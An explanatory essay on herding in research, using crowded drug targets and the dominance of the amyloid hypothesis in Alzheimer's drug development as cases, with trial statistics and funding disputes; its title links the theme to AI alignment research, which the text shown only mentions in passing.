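# Herding on one hypothesis: amyloid, crowded drug targets and correlated bets in AI alignment research

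## Drug targets, clinical trials and what herding means

Herding in research occurs when many organizations choose the same target or method at least partly because others have chosen it. Some of the best-documented cases come from drug development, where sponsors list their trials in public registries and each drug is eventually either approved or not. For decades, much of the research on Alzheimer's disease was based on the idea that a build-up of amyloid-beta, a short protein fragment, starts the disease. In cancer, hundreds of drug programmes now target a few molecules. If many projects depend on the same idea and it is wrong, they can all fail for the same reason, after spending money that could have tested other ideas. This risk exists wherever many groups choose their projects without a central plan, including in AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems do what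 people intend.

### From target to approval

A drug's target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug is meant to act on. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol by blocking their target, HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme the liver needs to make cholesterol. All the drugs that act on the same target in broadly the same way, as statins do, form a drug class. Choosing a target is also a bet on a hypothesis about the disease, in this case that lowering cholesterol in the blood reduces heart attacks. That hypothesis could have been false even if every statin had blocked the enzyme perfectly.

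Conter and Ion (2025) describe the route from there in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*. After laboratory and animal studies, a sponsor (the company or university behind the trial) asks a regulator for permission to test the drug in people. In phase 1, a small group of healthy volunteers or patients takes the drug, and the sponsor studies its safety, the range of doses and how the body processes it. Phase 2 brings in more patients and gives the first serious evidence of whether the drug helps them. Phase 3 is a much larger trial to confirm the benefit, track side effects and compare the drug with standard treatment. The sponsor applies for approval only after phase 3. In their data, which come from a commercial database of about 100,000 drugs, the three phases take about six years on average, and about ten for cancer drugs.

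Most drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, which the industry calls attrition. According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which covers 2014 to 2023, 47% of drugs passed phase 1, 28% passed phase 2, 55% passed phase 3 and 92% of those that reached a regulator went on to the market. Together, these rates mean that 6.7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. Conter and Ion arrive at a much higher 20.8%, but they cover a longer period and count each drug-disease pair by the furthest phase it reached in the United States, Japan or the European Union. Their figure for cancer is 8.4%. In both sources, the losses are worst in phase 2.

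*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, explains that phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests the target hypothesis. The review cites drugs from companies that use AI to find them. These drugs passed phase 1 at a rate of 80 to 90%, well above the industry average, but passed phase 2 at about 40%, roughly the historical norm. The sample was only about sixty molecules, so the exact rates may not hold. Still, the drop is what one would expect if AI had improved the chemistry but left the choice of target about as uncertain as before.

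Whether a trial counts as a success depends on its endpoints, the outcomes that the sponsor names in advance. The outcomes patients care about, such as survival or memory, may take years to show, so sponsors often measure something quicker, called a surrogate endpoint. The US drug regulator, the FDA, publishes a *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. The statute behind it defines a surrogate endpoint as a marker, such as a laboratory result or a scan, that does not directly measure clinical benefit. The FDA's everyday examples include blood pressure and the amount of HIV in the blood. Using a surrogate adds the hypothesis that a change in the marker will lead to a change in the patient's health. When every drug in a class relies on the same marker, they all share the risk that this hypothesis is wrong, as well as the risk that the target is wrong. The FDA stresses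 that surrogates need rigorous evaluation, and sometimes re-evaluation as the science changes.

### What a crowd of drugs can mean

Nobody disputes that drugs cluster on a few targets. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2025) counted about 13,600 pairings of a drug with a target in development at the end of 2024. Only 37 targets, about 2% of those counted, had 50 or more drugs each, and they made up roughly a quarter of the pairings. EGFR, a receptor that drives growth in many tumours, and GLP-1R, the receptor that recent obesity drugs act on, had the most, with 208 drugs each. The count omits some 11,000 drugs with no specified target, so the 37 targets' share of the whole pipeline could be different.

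L.E.K. measured convergence, which means many organizations working on the same idea, whatever the reason. People often call this herding, a word they use for at least four things that need separate treatment.

One is imitation. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, say that an investor herds when learning what others have done reverses her decision. They imagine 100 investors considering an emerging market. Twenty privately think it is a good investment and eighty think it is a bad one, so if they pooled their views they would stay out. But they decide one after another without sharing what they know. If the first few to decide are optimists, some of the pessimists may think they have misjudged the market and invest too. Most of the 100 can end up investing, even though eighty of them initially thought it was a bad investment.

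When people respond independently to the same evidence, their behaviour can look identical to herding. When interest rates jump, for example, many investors sell shares at once without needing to watch each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient, because each investor is responding sensibly to public news. The equivalent in the drug industry would be ten companies reading the same genetic study and each starting a programme the next year. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that distinguishing spurious herding from imitation is hard and perhaps impossible, because many factors can influence an investment and the data seldom reveal a motive. The New York Fed makes the same criticism of older research that treated clustered trades as herding.

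Drug data have this weakness too. *The clinical trial landscape of bispecific antibodies in non-small cell lung cancer*, a 2026 study of drugs that bind two targets at once, found that Chinese trials concentrate on a few proven combinations. It suggests that these carry less risk of failure when regulators are wary of redundant drugs, which is plausible, but the registry data could not test that explanation. The motives are probably mixed, because a rival's good phase 2 result is both evidence about the target and a reason to fear being left behind.

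Duplication is a separate complaint. It means repeating work whose result adds little to what another project already shows. Two companies can share a target without duplicating each other's work. L.E.K. notes that their drugs may bind different parts of the protein, use a new type of molecule or delivery, be given to patients selected by a genetic marker, or treat different diseases. A second trial of a shaky finding isn't duplication in this sense either, because its result can change what people believe. Wasteful repetition is also hard to spot early. In LifeSciVC's *Biotech Wisdom Of The Crowds* (2025), a venture investor reports never having heard an entrepreneur pitch a second-in-class product. Entrepreneurs all claim that their product differs in some useful way, and it usually takes mid- or late-stage trials, five to ten years after a company starts, to show that the difference has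 no value.

Correlated bets are projects that tend to succeed or fail together because they rest on a shared assumption. Drugs against IGF-1R, a growth-factor receptor that once looked like a promising cancer target, are an example. In *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023) traced 16 of these drugs through 183 trials with more than 12,000 patients, at an estimated cost of over $1.6 billion. Regulators approved none of them for cancer. There had been some warning, since the drugs cut tumour growth by less than 50% in half of the published animal data analysed in the paper.

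Conter and Ion found that, across the whole industry, a drug's chance of approval rises by 0.94 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the approval rate of other drugs on the same target. This is strong evidence that outcomes for drugs on the same target are correlated. But companies often enter after a first drug has succeeded, and their later approvals push the figure up even though they took little risk on the target.

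Bets on drugs can also be correlated when the drugs have different targets. An antibody that clears amyloid-beta from the brain acts on a different molecule from a pill that blocks an enzyme needed to produce amyloid-beta, but both will disappoint if amyloid-beta does not drive Alzheimer's disease.

### A definition that anyone can count

In *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development*, Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman (2026) define herding as five or more companies competing to develop drugs that modulate the same target. Their case is TIGIT, a protein on immune cells that 21 companies had pursued without any approvals by November 2025.

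This rule is easy to apply because it requires only a trial registry. But it doesn't distinguish companies that each reasoned their way to a target from companies that copied, or good targets from bad ones. Conter and Ion note that at least nine antibodies have won US approval against PD-1 or its partner PD-L1, molecules that tumours exploit to hold off immune cells. Yet by the five-company rule, PD-1 is as much a case of herding as IGF-1R, where nothing worked.

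McKinsey's *Charting the path to patients* defines herding by counting drugs rather than companies, and calls a target herded when more than five drugs are aimed at it. By that measure, herded targets rose from 16% of the pipelines of the ten largest drug companies in 2000 to 68% in 2020. *Jia Jenny Liu on ‘Herding’ in Oncology Drug Development* uses a broader definition that includes clustering around drug types and diseases as well as targets. Liu adds that herding "isn't inherently irrational".

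Crowds also form around unproven targets. L.E.K. attributes crowding to a cautious preference for well-characterized targets with less scientific risk. Yet Conter and Ion found that 65% of the drugs in trials that began in 2023 had a target with no earlier approval, compared with 32% in 1993. These findings may be compatible partly because a target such as TIGIT can become familiar, with plenty of published biology and many competing drugs, long before anyone shows that acting on it helps patients.

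### The arithmetic of a shared hypothesis

Conter and Ion write that a drug can fail because its target is not fundamental to the disease, because the drug does not affect the target enough, or because it is too toxic. If the target is wrong, every drug aimed at it fails. Toxicity can also make them all fail, if the harm comes from acting on the target rather than from a particular molecule. A simple model separates these shared risks from the risks specific to each drug. Suppose the hypothesis that acting on the target can help patients without unacceptable harm is true with probability q. If it is true, each drug independently works with probability r, and if it is false, none of them works.

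With a true hypothesis, all n drugs fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. Allowing for the chance that the hypothesis is false gives

P(at least one success) = q × (1 − (1 − r)^n).

The part in brackets gets closer to 1 as n grows, but the whole expression can never exceed q, so testing more drugs can't make up for a wrong target.

If q and r are both 0.3, a single drug has a 9% chance of success, which happens to be close to the real rate for cancer drugs entering phase 1. The table compares n drugs on one hypothesis with n drugs spread over n independent, equally promising hypotheses. When the drugs are spread out, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − qr)^n.

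| Number of drugs | All on one hypothesis | Each on its own hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 15% | 17% |
| 5 | 25% | 38% |
| 10 | 29% | 61% |
| 20 | 30% | 85% |

With two drugs the difference is small. With ten, the chance that at least one works is 29% if they all share a hypothesis and 61% if each tests a different one. The tenth drug on the shared hypothesis adds less than half a percentage point.

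The average number of successes, though, is 0.9 out of ten either way. When all ten drugs rest on one hypothesis, there is a 71% chance that none works, but if the hypothesis is true, three work on average. How useful the extra two are depends on how much they duplicate the first.

In this model, the outcomes of any two drugs based on the same hypothesis have a correlation of about 0.23. In *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, Lo and Siah found no historical estimate of such correlations and assumed 0.20 at each trial phase for a portfolio of rare-disease drugs with largely unrelated mechanisms. Drugs that share a target may well be more strongly correlated. Lo and Siah point out that an investor cannot remove this shared risk by buying more drugs that carry it.

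Conter and Ion's simulations with real approval records support the same conclusion. A single drug picked at random had a 79% chance of not being approved, while a random set of twenty had less than a 1% chance of containing no approved drug. When they instead picked targets at random and included every drug aimed at each one, the portfolios gave a worse return for their risk in every year they examined.

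The advantage of spreading out in the table depends on the assumption of "equal promise". If the favourite hypothesis had a 63% chance of being true and the alternatives 30% each, ten drugs on the favourite would be as likely to produce at least one success as ten spread across the alternatives. Spreading out can still help when the alternatives are weaker than the favourite. If the favourite had a 30% chance, ten independent alternatives with an 11% chance each would match it on the chance of at least one success, though they would yield fewer working drugs on average. Equal promise is also doubtful in the real cases. Many companies started working on PD-1 drugs after the first ones had already worked, when q was close to 1, and Alzheimer's researchers had reasons to rank amyloid above its rivals.

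## How Alzheimer's research converged on amyloid

Researchers favoured amyloid over its rivals mostly because of genetic evidence. In 1906 the German pathologist Alois Alzheimer described two kinds of deposit in the brain of a woman who had died with dementia: sticky plaques between the neurons and tangled fibres inside them. The plaques consist mainly of the protein amyloid-beta, and the tangles of another protein, tau. For most of the next century, nobody knew whether either deposit caused the disease or only resulted from it.

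The amyloid cascade hypothesis explains Alzheimer's as a sequence of events. Neurons make a long protein called the amyloid precursor protein, or APP. Two enzymes cut it, one after the other, and release a fragment called amyloid-beta. If the brain makes too much amyloid-beta, clears too little or makes a stickier form, the fragments clump together and settle as plaques. According to the hypothesis, this build-up causes changes in another protein, tau, which then forms tangles. Neurons lose their connections and die, and the person develops dementia.

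The order of events matters most to drug developers. If amyloid-beta starts the sequence, removing it early enough should prevent everything that follows. If other damage produces the plaques, they are like gravestones, as some critics put it, and clearing them won't save any neurons.

### From a peptide to a hypothesis

In 1984 George Glenner and Caine Wong isolated amyloid-beta from blood vessels in the brains of people with Alzheimer's and worked out part of its sequence. Geneticists used that sequence to look for the gene behind the protein, and by 1987 several groups had found it, APP, on chromosome 21. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of that chromosome, and most of them develop plaques by middle age. In 1991 researchers traced some inherited Alzheimer's to mutations in the APP gene itself (Piller, 2022, *Blots on a Field?*).

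The geneticist John Hardy and David Allsop proposed the sequence the same year. *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis in Alzheimer's Disease* quotes their prediction that amyloid deposits, tangles and neuron death would occur in that order in all cases, whatever started the process. Hardy and Gerald Higgins gave the hypothesis its best-known form in 1992. *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis 2.0 for Alzheimer's Disease and Aging-Associated Cognitive Decline* reproduces the passage in which they call amyloid-beta deposits "the causative agent of Alzheimer's pathology" and describe the tangles, cell loss and dementia as direct results.

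In 1995 geneticists found that mutations in two more genes, presenilin 1 and presenilin 2, cause early-onset Alzheimer's. The presenilins turned out to be part of the enzyme that makes the final cut in APP. Mutations in APP and in the enzyme that cuts it therefore cause the same disease, which is hard to explain if amyloid-beta is only a by-product. Researchers have since identified about 300 such mutations, which cause the disease to start between ages 22 and 60.

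The genetic evidence had gaps, though. Early-onset disease makes up only about 5% of cases, so applying the hypothesis to everyone else required a further assumption. The presenilin mutations also differ in their effects. *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis in Alzheimer's Disease* notes that some raise amyloid-beta production, while others lower it, stop it or change the ratio of the sticky form to the ordinary one.

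Experiments in mice then suggested that amyloid plaques could be treated. In the mid-1990s the biotechnology company Athena Neurosciences bred mice with a mutated human APP gene, which developed plaques in their brains. Elan, which had bought Athena, reported in 1999 that vaccinating such mice with amyloid-beta largely prevented plaques in young mice and reduced them in older ones. But these mice do not develop tangles or lose neurons on the scale that patients do. The experiment showed that an immune response could clear plaques, but not whether clearing them would help a person with dementia.

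By 2002, when Hardy and Dennis Selkoe of Harvard reviewed the hypothesis, it faced a serious objection that the number of plaques in a patient's brain correlated poorly with the severity of the dementia. Hardy and Selkoe gave a larger role to oligomers, small clumps of amyloid-beta that stay dissolved and may harm the connections between neurons before plaques form. This made biological sense, but it made the hypothesis harder to refute, because a drug that cleared the plaques without helping patients could have missed the harmful form.

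Karran and Hardy (2014), in *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs*, give two reasons why so many drug programmes targeted amyloid: the hypothesis offered a coherent account of the disease, and chemists already had several plausible ways to act on amyloid-beta. Researchers had other hypotheses to choose from. *Effects of different kinds of anti-Alzheimer's disease drugs on cognitive improvement* lists ones based on tau, the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, the cell's energy supply, calcium balance and inflammation.

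So far this looks like what Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding, in which many people respond sensibly to the same public evidence. Researchers with other ideas complain that the field then made it hard to work on anything else.

### Testimony about crowding out

In 2019 Sharon Begley, a journalist at the health news site STAT, interviewed more than two dozen scientists whose ideas fell outside the amyloid hypothesis. Several called the leading amyloid researchers a "cabal", but Begley did not find a conspiracy. By her account, the amyloid researchers sincerely believed that concentrating on their hypothesis was the surest way to a drug. The scientists she interviewed described ordinary decisions by reviewers, editors and employers, most of which favored amyloid.

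Many of those decisions were about grants. Rachael Neve, who helped discover the APP gene, wanted to study how neurons die. She recalled an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) telling her to collaborate with "the amyloid people" if she wanted more grants from the institute. George Perry, a longtime critic of the hypothesis, said a friend on a review panel had told him that one of his proposals was rejected because of his position on amyloid.

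The best-documented case is Ruth Itzhaki, a neurobiologist at the University of Manchester who found herpes simplex virus in the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's. In 2004 she applied for an Alzheimer's Association fellowship meant for work that challenges prevailing views. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks. Another marked her down because there was no conclusive evidence that the virus played a major role, and a third called the subject "a fringe topic". Many applicants were competing for little money, so two poor reviews were enough to get her application rejected.

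Rejections from journals made it even harder to win grants. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected Itzhaki's 1991 paper on the virus before a lesser-known one accepted it. In 2010 a grant reviewer held it against her that she had published few papers in the most highly regarded journals. She also applied every year to speak at the field's main conference, but the organizers gave her only one ten-minute talk, after Perry lobbied for it.

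Younger scientists could avoid these fights by changing subjects. In 2002, Malú Tansey gave her first university talk as a junior faculty member, on brain inflammation. A senior colleague stood up and said that inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She later concentrated on Parkinson's disease. Nikolaos Robakis of Mount Sinai said one of his postdoctoral researchers watched his grant proposals fail and moved to a safer subject.

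Raymond Tesi, who wanted to develop an anti-inflammatory drug, said drug companies all asked leading researchers what to do and all got the same answer. A veteran industry scientist told Begley that executives who backed an amyloid drug kept their jobs when it failed, because the experts had recommended it, while the failure of an unusual drug could end a career. If these accounts are right, the number of companies with amyloid programmes overstated how many had independently judged amyloid to be the best target.

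Schilder, Veening-Griffioen and colleagues (2020) write in *Pathways in the Drug Development for Alzheimer's Disease (1906-2016)* that the growing use of genetically modified mice probably reinforced the focus on amyloid. They point out that most of these mice carry mutations from the inherited, early-onset disease. Amyloid-beta is the cause by design in these animals, so an amyloid drug has a good chance of looking effective, while a drug for some other cause may have nothing to act on.

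Diagnostic criteria can have a similar effect. In 2018 a working group of the Alzheimer's Association and the National Institute on Aging, the part of NIH that funds most Alzheimer's research, proposed that researchers define the disease by signs of amyloid and tau in the living brain instead of by symptoms. Under that definition, someone with the symptoms but no amyloid has a different disease. This solved a problem, because earlier trials had enrolled people with no amyloid to remove. It also means a study recruiting by these criteria can't find a case of Alzheimer's without amyloid.

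This testimony is limited evidence, because Begley sought out people with unpopular ideas and most grant applications fail, including those from amyloid researchers. A reviewer may also reject a rival idea because the evidence for it is weak. Accounts from people with less reason to complain count for more. Zaven Khachaturian, who oversaw NIH's early Alzheimer's funding, said the subject had turned into "an almost religious belief system". Robakis made similar criticisms although NIH had funded him continuously.

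The resulting loss to the field is much less certain. Daniel Alkon, a former NIH neuroscientist, believes research would be 10 or 15 years further ahead if amyloid had not dominated it. But his own alternative drug, bryostatin, had produced only so-so results in a small trial by 2019. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* argues that drugs aimed at other targets have also failed to change the course of the disease.

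### The reply that there was too little money

Leading amyloid researchers told Begley that other ideas lacked funding because the whole field did. Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California said reviewers had a responsibility to choose the most promising studies, and he disagreed that more openness would have brought faster progress. Selkoe blamed low funding and did not think anyone had tried to block other approaches, but he conceded that "if we had done broader research we would be more advanced now".

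The budget was tight. Benowitz (1996), in *Does NIA Spend Too Much On Alzheimer's?*, put NIH's Alzheimer's-related spending at $311 million in 1995, and Begley gives $425 million for 2012. The second figure is 37% higher, but US consumer prices rose by about 50% over the same period, so the budget shrank in real terms if the two figures count the same things. Congress then increased funding. Spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias grew nearly 4.5-fold between 2015 and 2020, to $2.87 billion, according to a National Institute on Aging passage quoted by the GHR Foundation.

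A small budget explains why many good proposals went unfunded, but not why proposals outside the amyloid hypothesis were rejected more often. It may have made that imbalance worse, since reviewers who can fund only a few projects are less likely to choose one they expect to fail. If the budget was the main constraint, research should have broadened once money arrived, and the mix of drugs in trials did broaden after 2016. But by then amyloid drugs had also failed repeatedly, which would have pushed researchers towards other targets on any budget.

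### Half of the money or a seventh of the projects

Estimates of amyloid's share of research funding range from under 14% to 90%. The highest comes from Tesi, who told Begley that in 2015 about 90% of NIH, industry and foundation spending rested on the idea that removing amyloid would work. Tesi ran a company with a rival drug and gave no calculation, so the figure is best treated as an impression.

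Piller reports that in the 2022 fiscal year NIH spent about $1.6 billion, roughly half its Alzheimer's funding, on projects that mention amyloid. By contrast, the Alzheimer's Association says in *Contrary to Clear, Verifiable Facts, Secretary Kennedy Continues to Repeat Harmful Myths* that less than 14% of new NIH Alzheimer's projects from 2014 to 2023 focused on amyloid-beta as the therapeutic target. The Association does not explain in the statement how it sorted the projects.

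Both figures can be true because they measure different things. In a hypothetical set of 100 equal-sized grants, 14 fund the development of treatments against amyloid-beta, and another 36 mention it for other reasons. One of those 36 might fund a test of an anti-inflammatory drug in mice with plaques, another a study that scans volunteers for amyloid before enrolling them, and a third an attempt to show that amyloid-beta is harmless. Half the money then goes to projects that mention amyloid, and 14% of the projects target it.

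The 50% figure overstates commitment to the hypothesis because it includes work on rival ideas, while the 14% figure probably understates it. The 14% figure leaves out laboratory studies of how amyloid-beta damages neurons, which depend heavily on the hypothesis even though they don't test a treatment. Its denominator also appears to include every new Alzheimer's project, and many of those, such as studies of care or of who gets the disease, have no therapeutic target. If only 30 in every 100 projects had one, amyloid's 14 would be nearly half of them.

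The useful measure of how correlated the field's bets were would be the share of projects that would lose most of their value if amyloid-beta turned out not to drive the disease. That share probably lies between the two figures.

### Amyloid's share of drugs in trials

Trial registries give a firmer count, though they mostly reflect companies' choices. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, found 413 Alzheimer's trials registered in the US public database from 2002 to 2012. Industry alone paid for 78% of them and NIH alone for about 7%. Jeffrey Cummings's group has published an annual count since 2016. The table's 2016 and 2026 shares come from a release by UNLV (2026), Cummings's university. Its 2022 count comes from *Tau and neuroinflammation in Alzheimer's disease* and its 2024 count from *Morphological and Molecular Profiling of Amyloid-β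 Species in Alzheimer's Pathogenesis*.

| Drugs in trials | Aimed at amyloid | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012, disease-modifying only | 70 of 146 | 48% |
| 2002–2012, all | 70 of 244 | 29% |
| 2016, all | not given | about 33% |
| 2022, all | 20 of 143 | 14% |
| 2024, all | 23 of 127 | 18% |
| 2026, all | about 28 of 158 | 18% |

The top two rows describe the same 70 amyloid compounds. They made up almost half of the drugs meant to change the course of the disease, while 13 compounds targeted tau. Amyloid's share drops to 29% when the total includes drugs that only ease symptoms, such as those that temporarily boost memory. Later figures can be confusing for the same reason. *Tau and neuroinflammation in Alzheimer's disease* gives amyloid's 2022 share as 16.8%, which matches 20 of the roughly 119 disease-modifying drugs, not 20 of all 143 drugs.

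Measured the same way, amyloid's share has fallen by almost half since 2016. *Clinical trials of new drugs for Alzheimer disease* suggests the turning point may have been 2019, when the number of anti-amyloid trials dropped. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) reports that tau drugs and drugs for inflammation or immune problems each went from 6% of the pipeline to about 20% over the ten years to 2026.

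The number of amyloid programmes that companies gave up is less clear, because sources differ on how many drugs were in trials ten years ago. ADDF (2026), a foundation that funds Alzheimer's drug research, says there were 93. A third of that is 31, close to today's 28 amyloid drugs, so amyloid's share would have fallen almost entirely because other drugs joined the pipeline. The Alzheimer's Association says the number of drugs has grown by 35%, which implies about 117 in 2016, with 39 aimed at amyloid. On that count, the number of amyloid programmes would have fallen by about a quarter.

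Counting drugs also understates how much of the effort went into amyloid, because a small early trial counts as much as a large late one. In the 2002–2012 data, the average phase 3 trial of an immunotherapy, which at the time usually meant an antibody or vaccine against amyloid, had about 1,320 patients and lasted 139 weeks, compared with 314 patients and 35 weeks for a memory-boosting drug. Multiplying patients by weeks makes the average immunotherapy trial about 17 times as large. The annual counts also leave out gene therapies, stem cells, devices and lifestyle programmes, as well as some trials run outside the United States.

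### A century of citations

Schilder and colleagues studied citations instead of funding. They collected 43,637 papers on Alzheimer's from 1906 to 2016 and sorted them into basic research, preclinical work on possible treatments and clinical trials. Then they linked each paper to the earlier ones it cites and counted how many citation routes from the oldest papers to the newest pass through each link. The links on the most routes form what they call the main path.

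The studies on this path from the 1960s are about plaques and tangles. The subject changes to acetylcholine around 1975 and to amyloid-beta in the mid-1980s, and stays there until 2000. It then widens to include metabolism and metals in the brain, before narrowing again around 2011 to the structure of amyloid-beta and ways to block it.

In the clinical papers, by contrast, the main path consists mostly of work on drugs that preserve acetylcholine, followed by studies of antipsychotics, vitamins and statins. Only one paper on the path concerns an amyloid drug. Amyloid research became more common in the clinical literature after 2001, but much later than in the laboratory. Schilder and colleagues note that researchers generally don't publish work on failed drugs, which may explain part of the gap.

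They interpret the overall pattern as a risk of lock-in, in which a narrow range of ideas in basic research leaves drug developers with fewer options later. The order of events fits that reading. But main path analysis picks out a dominant line of work in almost any field, and it counts a citation the same whether the citing author agrees with the earlier paper or attacks it. It can show that amyloid became central, but not whether scientists were persuaded or pressured.

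### Were other hypotheses shut down?

That question became political in May 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told a House subcommittee that for 20 years the government had directed Alzheimer's research to one hypothesis and "any other hypotheses were shut down". At a Senate hearing a few days later, he said NIH had refused to fund alternatives. The Alzheimer's Association answered the House testimony with its 14% figure and called the claim "demonstrably false". UsAgainstAlzheimer's, another patient group, called the Senate remarks false in *Misinformation on Existing Alzheimer's Research Hinders Pathways to Cures* (2025).

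Taken literally, Kennedy's claim is wrong, and Begley's own article contains evidence against it. In 2019 NIH was paying for a 130-patient trial of an antiviral drug for Alzheimer's, the kind of treatment Itzhaki's work suggested. Tansey still had two grants to study inflammation in the disease. The trial registries also show dozens of drugs aimed at other targets throughout the period.

The Association's reply doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that researchers with other ideas were at a disadvantage for years. Kennedy's 20 years began around 2005, while the Association's count starts in 2014 and covers the years when the budget grew fastest. Much of the testimony is about decisions made before then. A count of funded projects also can't show whether the selection was biased. Testing that would require comparing reviewers' scores for amyloid and non-amyloid proposals of similar quality, and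 NIH's public database lists only funded projects. Even data on rejected applications would leave out people like Robakis's postdoctoral researcher, who changed fields instead of applying.

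## What the anti-amyloid antibody trials cost and found

Complaints that the amyloid hypothesis crowded out other ideas would be weaker if it had produced a good treatment. Companies tested the hypothesis most directly with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that bind to amyloid-beta so that the immune system can clear it. Seven of these antibodies have phase 3 trial results.

Researchers measure plaque with a PET scan, using a radioactive tracer that sticks to it, and report the amount in centiloids. A score of 0 is typical of a healthy young adult, and 100 is typical of someone with mild Alzheimer's dementia. Most of the later trials measured the severity of the disease itself on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes, or CDR-SB. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then scores six areas, from memory to personal care, between 0 and 3.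 The total runs from 0 to 18, and higher scores are worse.

The table draws on the companies' reports of their phase 3 trials. Plaque removed and points saved are differences from placebo, measured after about 18 months in most trials and 27 months for gantenerumab.

| Antibody | Company | People in phase 3 | Plaque removed | Clinical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bapineuzumab | Pfizer and Janssen | 2,452 in two trials | Little | No benefit |
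| Solanezumab | Lilly | 4,181 in three trials | Little or none | Missed its main endpoint in all three |
| Crenezumab | Roche | 1,619 in two trials | Little or none | No benefit; Roche stopped both trials early |
| Gantenerumab | Roche | 1,965 in two trials | 66 and 56 centiloids | 0.31 and 0.19 points saved, neither statistically significant |
| Aducanumab | Biogen | 3,285 in two trials | 59% and 71% at the high dose | 0.39 points saved in one trial, none in the other |
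| Lecanemab | Eisai and Biogen | 1,795 in one trial | 59 centiloids | 0.45 points saved |
| Donanemab | Lilly | 1,736 in one trial | About 87 centiloids | 0.70 points saved |

In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because it cleared plaque, which the agency accepted as a surrogate endpoint. Biogen later withdrew the drug. Lecanemab and donanemab are sold in the United States and other countries.

### Why the early failures were weak tests

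An anti-amyloid antibody works only if it removes plaque and removing plaque slows the disease. Bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab failed to remove plaque, so their trials could not show much about whether removing it slows the disease. The trials do count against some narrower ideas, such as the idea that clearing dissolved amyloid-beta helps patients. Solanezumab binds this dissolved form, and it did not help patients noticeably.

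The early trials also enrolled some people with no amyloid plaque, because doctors chose participants by their symptoms. The World Dementia Council points out that such a trial tests both the drug and the selection of patients. Suppose an antibody prevents half a point of decline in people with plaque and none in anyone else. If a quarter of the participants have no plaque, the average benefit falls to 0.375 points, and the trial needs about 78% more participants to detect it as reliably.

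Gantenerumab's failure is harder to explain away. Roche enrolled people with confirmed amyloid, and the drug removed about as much plaque as lecanemab did, yet both trials missed their main endpoint. Although gantenerumab failed and lecanemab was approved, their results differed less than those outcomes suggest. Gantenerumab slowed decline by 0.31 points in its better trial and lecanemab slowed it by 0.45, and the margins of error overlap.

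### Half a point on an 18-point scale

In the lecanemab trial, people on placebo got worse by 1.66 points in 18 months and people on the drug by 1.21. Nobody disputes the 0.45-point difference, but it sounds larger when described as 27% slower decline, or about five months' delay at the placebo group's pace, than as 2.5% of the full scale. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026), Robert Howard, a professor of old age psychiatry at University College London (UCL), puts the benefits at around 2% of the range of the tests and says they reached statistical significance only because the trials were so large.

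Neither percentage shows whether a patient would notice the effect. Dividing by 18 makes any drug for early Alzheimer's look weak, because these patients start at around 3 or 4 points and could not worsen by 18 in a year and a half. A small effect can look large when divided by the placebo group's decline, which is also small.

Researchers therefore also use thresholds for how large a change must be to matter to a patient. In the donanemab trial, Lilly used 1 point on the CDR-SB for people with mild cognitive impairment, the stage before dementia, and 2 points for people with mild dementia. Lecanemab's average benefit of 0.45 points is well below both. But even a drug that stopped all decline in the lecanemab trial would have had an average benefit of only 1.66 points, which is also below the 2-point threshold. The thresholds describe change in one person, and an average of 0.45 could mean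 that everyone benefited a little or that a minority benefited a lot.

Counting the patients who got worse avoids some of this trouble. Over 18 months in the donanemab trial, 23% of people on the drug moved to a worse stage of disease, compared with 34% on placebo, or about 11 fewer for every 100 people treated.

The main side effect is ARIA (amyloid-related imaging abnormalities), which means swelling or small bleeds that show up on a brain scan. Donanemab caused swelling in about 22 more people per 100 than placebo did, and about 6 per 100 treated people had symptoms from it. Lilly's investigators attributed three deaths to the drug and one to placebo. Swelling was much more common in treated people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant (41%) than in those with none (16%).

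Swelling could also bias the results, because a patient who needs extra scans may guess that they are getting the drug. Lilly's analysts checked for this by leaving out scores recorded after swelling or an infusion reaction. Patients on the drug still declined more slowly than those on placebo on the trial's main scale, which combines memory tests with daily tasks.

### The Cochrane review and its critics

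In April 2026 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, published an analysis of 17 placebo-controlled trials with 20,342 participants. Companies that made the antibodies had funded all the trials. According to Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, the drugs' effect on memory, thinking and dementia severity at 18 months is "trivial", and their effect on daily functioning is small at best. Brain swelling affected 119 people per 1,000 on an antibody and 12 per 1,000 on placebo, but the reviewers found no increase in deaths or other serious harms. They recommended that future research on changing the course of the disease focus on other mechanisms.

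The pooled benefit was 0.11 standard deviations on a memory and thinking test and 0.12 on the CDR-SB. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient on an antibody would do better than one on placebo about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a drug with no effect.

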